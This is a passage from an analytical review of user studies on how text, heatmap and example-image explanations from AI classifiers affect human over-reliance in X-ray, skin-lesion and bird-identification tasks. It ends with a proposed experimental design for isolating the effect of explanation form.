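| Wrong suggestion | Text against both | −7.3 |
| Right suggestion, poor explanation | Text against heatmap | +6.6 |
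| Right suggestion, poor explanation | Text against both | +5.7 |
| Right and good, or wrong and poor | Both against no explanation | +6.3 |
| Right and good, or wrong and poor | Both against heatmap | +4.5 |
| Right and good, or wrong and poor | Both against text | +7.1 |

Text alone led to over-reliance, which means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. The effect was largest when a wrong suggestion came with a good explanation: participants were then 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI with text than with no explanation. But text also made them more likely to accept correct suggestions with poor explanations. Overall, they agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text and an average of 63.8% of the time in the other conditions.

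This helps explain why the conditions were about equal overall. The AI was right more than twice as often as it was wrong, so a gain of about 2.7 points on right suggestions would cancel a loss of 6.2 points on wrong ones.

Adding a heatmap to the text removed the extra errors on wrong suggestions. Kayser and colleagues think that the two forms complement each other, and that an incoherent heatmap can alert people to a mistake. Some evidence supports the second idea, because participants who correctly rejected a suggestion found heatmaps more useful the lower radiologists had rated those heatmaps. This pattern did not appear for text alone or for text and heatmap together, so it is unclear how the combination worked. Participants who saw both forms also had more information.

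A drawback of the combination is that a poor heatmap can make people doubt a correct suggestion. When a good explanation accompanied a wrong suggestion, or a poor explanation accompanied a correct one, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heatmaps alone and by 3.9 points with both, though the second drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

The benefit of combining the forms in matching cases is the most reliable result, because it remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Its size is less certain, since the paper gives the gain as 6.3 points in one passage and apparently as 4.3 in another. Some of the other effects were no longer significant after the correction. The over-reliance results were significant only at the 5% level before the correction, so they need support from other experiments.

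Participants preferred text. They gave it an average rank of 1.85 out of 4, ahead of both forms together (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and heatmaps (3.11). They also believed the heatmap model was 17% less accurate than the text model, although the two were equally accurate. Their low opinion of heatmaps fits the complaints of the birders Kim and colleagues interviewed. It would be a mistake to choose an explanation based on these preferences, because text led to the most errors when the AI was wrong.

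### Skin photographs, lay people and doctors

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. They randomly assigned every participant to one of four conditions. One group saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The others saw the diagnosis with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with similar photographs that had the same diagnosis, or with text from GPT-4V, a vision-language model. No group saw a heatmap and text together.

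The lay people had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from an ordinary mole. Each judged 12 photographs with and without the AI, which was right on ten of them and wrong on two. Without it, they were right 69.7% of the time. The table shows how much the AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points:

| Shown with the diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
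| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The heatmap made almost no difference compared with showing only the diagnosis and confidence. Text had the largest effect, both helpful and harmful. When the AI was wrong, text did more damage than the plain diagnosis, by an adjusted estimate of 4.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3). The direction of this difference is fairly clear, but the interval is too wide to establish its size.

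Text came out best over all the photographs, but this depends on how often the AI was right. For a choice between two answers, a person's accuracy is

$$A = p\,a_R + (1-p)(1-a_W)$$

where $p$ is the share of cases in which the AI is right, $a_R$ is how often the person accepts a right answer, and $a_W$ is how often the person accepts a wrong one. If an explanation raises both acceptance rates by the same amount $x$, accuracy changes by $(2p-1)x$. That is an improvement whenever the AI is right more than half the time, even though the person has become no better at spotting its errors.

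Compared with the plain diagnosis, text raised acceptance of right answers by 4.8 points and of wrong answers by 6.5. With an AI that is right on ten photographs out of twelve, the net gain is 0.833 × 4.8 − 0.167 × 6.5 = 2.9 points, which matches the advantage in the table. If both effects stayed the same size, text would stop helping once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%. Text seems to have made people more willing to agree with a fairly good AI, but no better at telling when to agree.

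Poor text was persuasive here too. Three dermatologists rated the explanations, and the researchers analyzed the low-rated ones separately. When the AI was right, lay people did 11.7 points better with low-rated text than with low-rated heatmaps. Kayser and colleagues found the same pattern on X-rays, with a difference of 6.6 points.

GPT-4V rarely invented a symptom. More often it cited a standard criterion that was only partly met or hard to judge in the photograph. When the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, the text explanation included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half". This may be roughly true of the mole and still support the wrong diagnosis. A heatmap of the same mole could not have been used to state this reason.

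Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made its text sound confident. Some of the effect could therefore come from the confident tone, which text doesn't have to have.

### Were the doctors really more resistant?

The physicians had the harder task of typing in up to three diagnoses for each photograph. Their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI. The AI's diagnosis without an explanation raised this by 25.8 percentage points and text explanations raised it by 17.7, with heatmaps and similar photographs in between. The difference between text and the diagnosis alone was not significant. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed in any condition, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them.

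That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because bad advice can't much lower the accuracy of people who are right only 11.5% of the time. The lay people started at about 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further.

The researchers tried to allow for the harder task by giving it to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. This suggests that experience helps. But part of the evidence is a count of "deferential" participants, those who were never right when the AI was wrong, and this count can't distinguish people who deferred to the AI from people who found the photographs difficult. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of missing both of two cases where the AI was wrong, and so of being counted as deferential.

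On the same measure, the share of deferential physicians in the text condition was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer before giving their own. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This seems sensible and would be easy to copy in a bird app, though the order did not affect final accuracy.

Text had one benefit for the physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better with text explanations than without the AI (a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08). Among lay people, text made confidence match accuracy less well when the AI was wrong.

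### Sentences or similar birds

The closest experiment on birds compared text with example photographs, not heatmaps. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) reports on its 136 participants, and *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) is a later analysis of the same group. A short identification test divided the participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts.

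The text explanations came from a reimplementation of Hendricks and colleagues' explanation generator for bird images. The visual explanations were the three training photographs most similar to the new one, as measured by the classifier's image features. Each participant saw only one type of explanation. For each of 12 birds from CUB, participants named the species, saw the AI's label and the explanation, and then named the species again.

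The researchers chose the birds so that each participant saw three birds for each combination of a right or wrong label and a correct or incorrect explanation. A sentence counted as correct if it fitted a field guide's description of the predicted species. In an example from *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, by Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, the AI wrongly predicted "American goldfinch" and the sentence correctly described that species as a small yellow bird with black and white wings. Example photographs counted as correct if all three showed the predicted species, and as incorrect if at least two did not. For a correctly labelled Nashville warbler, the incorrect examples were a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart.

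Experts improved from 48.2% to 56.9% with text and from 45.8% to 55.4% with photographs. The AI was right on half of the birds, so the experts did better than they would have by accepting every label. Non-experts improved from 6% to 45.8% with text and from 8% to 43.0% with photographs, so most of their right answers must have come from the AI.

Incorrect explanations reduced non-experts' accuracy more when they were photographs than when they were text. Accuracy was about 49% with correct explanations of either kind, but fell to 42.9% with incorrect text and 36.7% with incorrect photographs. Non-experts often rejected a correct label when the three photographs showed other birds.

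Experts had the opposite problem when the label was wrong. Those whose first answer was right kept it 57% of the time when the photographs were incorrect, but only 29% of the time when all three showed the wrongly predicted species. Three photographs matching the wrong label apparently led experts to abandon correct identifications. Text had no significant effect of this kind.

The researchers describe the photographs as more deceptive than text, but one could equally say that people noticed what the photographs showed. A sentence that wrongly gives a cerulean warbler a grey head contains one small error, while three photographs of other species are obviously wrong. People may have reacted more to the size of the error than to the form of the explanation.

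The selection of birds also meant that noticing an incorrect explanation could not help people spot a wrong label, because incorrect explanations came with right labels as often as with wrong ones. In the X-ray study, wrong suggestions generally had less correct explanations, so it was reasonable to doubt a suggestion because of a strange heatmap. A real bird app would probably be more like the X-ray study, because photographs of several species in an explanation suggest that the classifier had trouble identifying the bird.

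The results show almost nothing about whether non-experts keep their own right answers, because non-experts gave so few. If the wrongly labelled birds were as hard as the others, the whole text group gave only about ten right answers on them, and the photograph group about a dozen.

Morrison and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations by adding words such as "definitely" to some and "might be" to others. The tone had no significant effect on how participants used the AI's labels. This makes it somewhat less likely that a confident tone explains the skin-disease results, although a whole paragraph of confident medical prose is a bigger change than a word or two.

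### Form, amount and correctness

Spitzer and colleagues advise readers not to compare their two forms of explanation directly, because a list of features and a set of photographs contain different information. The same objection applies to the medical comparisons.

The sentences in the X-ray study could mention the location, size and severity of a finding, how certain it was, and what else it might be. The heatmap, which came from a 7 by 7 grid, showed only roughly where the evidence was. If people trusted the text more, they may have been responding to the extra detail. Their trust might differ just as much between a long caption and a short one.

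Correctness is also difficult to equalise between text and heatmaps. Kayser and colleagues do not treat their ratings of the two as comparable, because a sentence is more specific than a heatmap and so can contain more correct and more incorrect information. Comparing "good" text with "good" heatmaps therefore doesn't hold correctness constant.

Another difference is that in both medical experiments, the Grad-CAM heatmap depended on the classifier's gradients, while the text generator received the label and wrote a case for it. That alone could make text more misleading when the label is wrong. But text doesn't have to be generated this way. For example, FaithTrace's phrase "wetland habitat" for the jay labelled as a heron would make many birders suspicious. An experiment with such phrases might find less over-reliance on text.

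Text can't be persuasive only because it is correct, since low-rated text was more persuasive than low-rated heatmaps in both medical studies. In the bird experiment too, people's use of the AI depended less on whether the text was correct than on whether the photographs were correct. This is the most consistent result across the three experiments, and it is worrying for text explanations. The experiments don't show whether people trust sentences as such or can't easily find the errors in them.

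*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) tries to equalise the information in two visual forms, highlighted features and similar example images. The researchers highlighted the important features in both the new image and the examples. When the highlights were similar, they treated the two forms as carrying about the same information. This control is useful but partial. If the heads of a new grebe and three training grebes are all highlighted, a viewer who is shown the examples still gets three more views of a red eye.

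### A design that would isolate the form

Researchers could express the same fact about a classifier in several forms. Suppose they remove each part of a computer-drawn bird in turn and find that the class score depends mainly on the head. One group would see a heatmap concentrated on the head, another a box around it, and another the sentence "The classifier relied mainly on the head." A fourth group would see only the label. The sentence names no colour or field mark, so it gives no more information than the pictures.

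The box group would fill a gap, since none of the three experiments tested boxes. Workers did compare Hendricks and colleagues' explanations with and without boxes, but they did not have to catch wrong labels.

To vary correctness separately, the researchers would give some people in each group a false version of the explanation that points to the wings. They would also need to check that the forms are equally easy to understand, for instance by asking people which part the explanation referred to. If half the viewers misread the heatmap, it would convey less usable information than the sentence.

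Colour is harder to match between visual and text explanations, because a heatmap can't represent "red". A pair of pictures can, if one shows the bird with its red eye and the other shows it with the eye repainted black, each with its class score. The matching text would be "The score falls from 8 to 3 when the eye is black instead of red." Both explanations would then include the eye, its colour and the size of the effect.

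The task should allow participants' accuracy to fall as well as rise. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) uses a suitable one. Participants see three examples each of Le Conte's and Savannah sparrows, then classify ten new photographs as one or the other. In one condition, the only help they get is the AI's label. Guessing would be right half the time, so bad advice could measurably lower even beginners' accuracy.

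Such an experiment would also have to be large. Each group would need roughly 1,100 judgements of wrong labels to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 6-percentage-point difference in how often people accept them, and more if one person's judgements tend to be alike. Xu and colleagues' lay participants judged two wrong diagnoses each, which gave only about 310 judgements per explanation.
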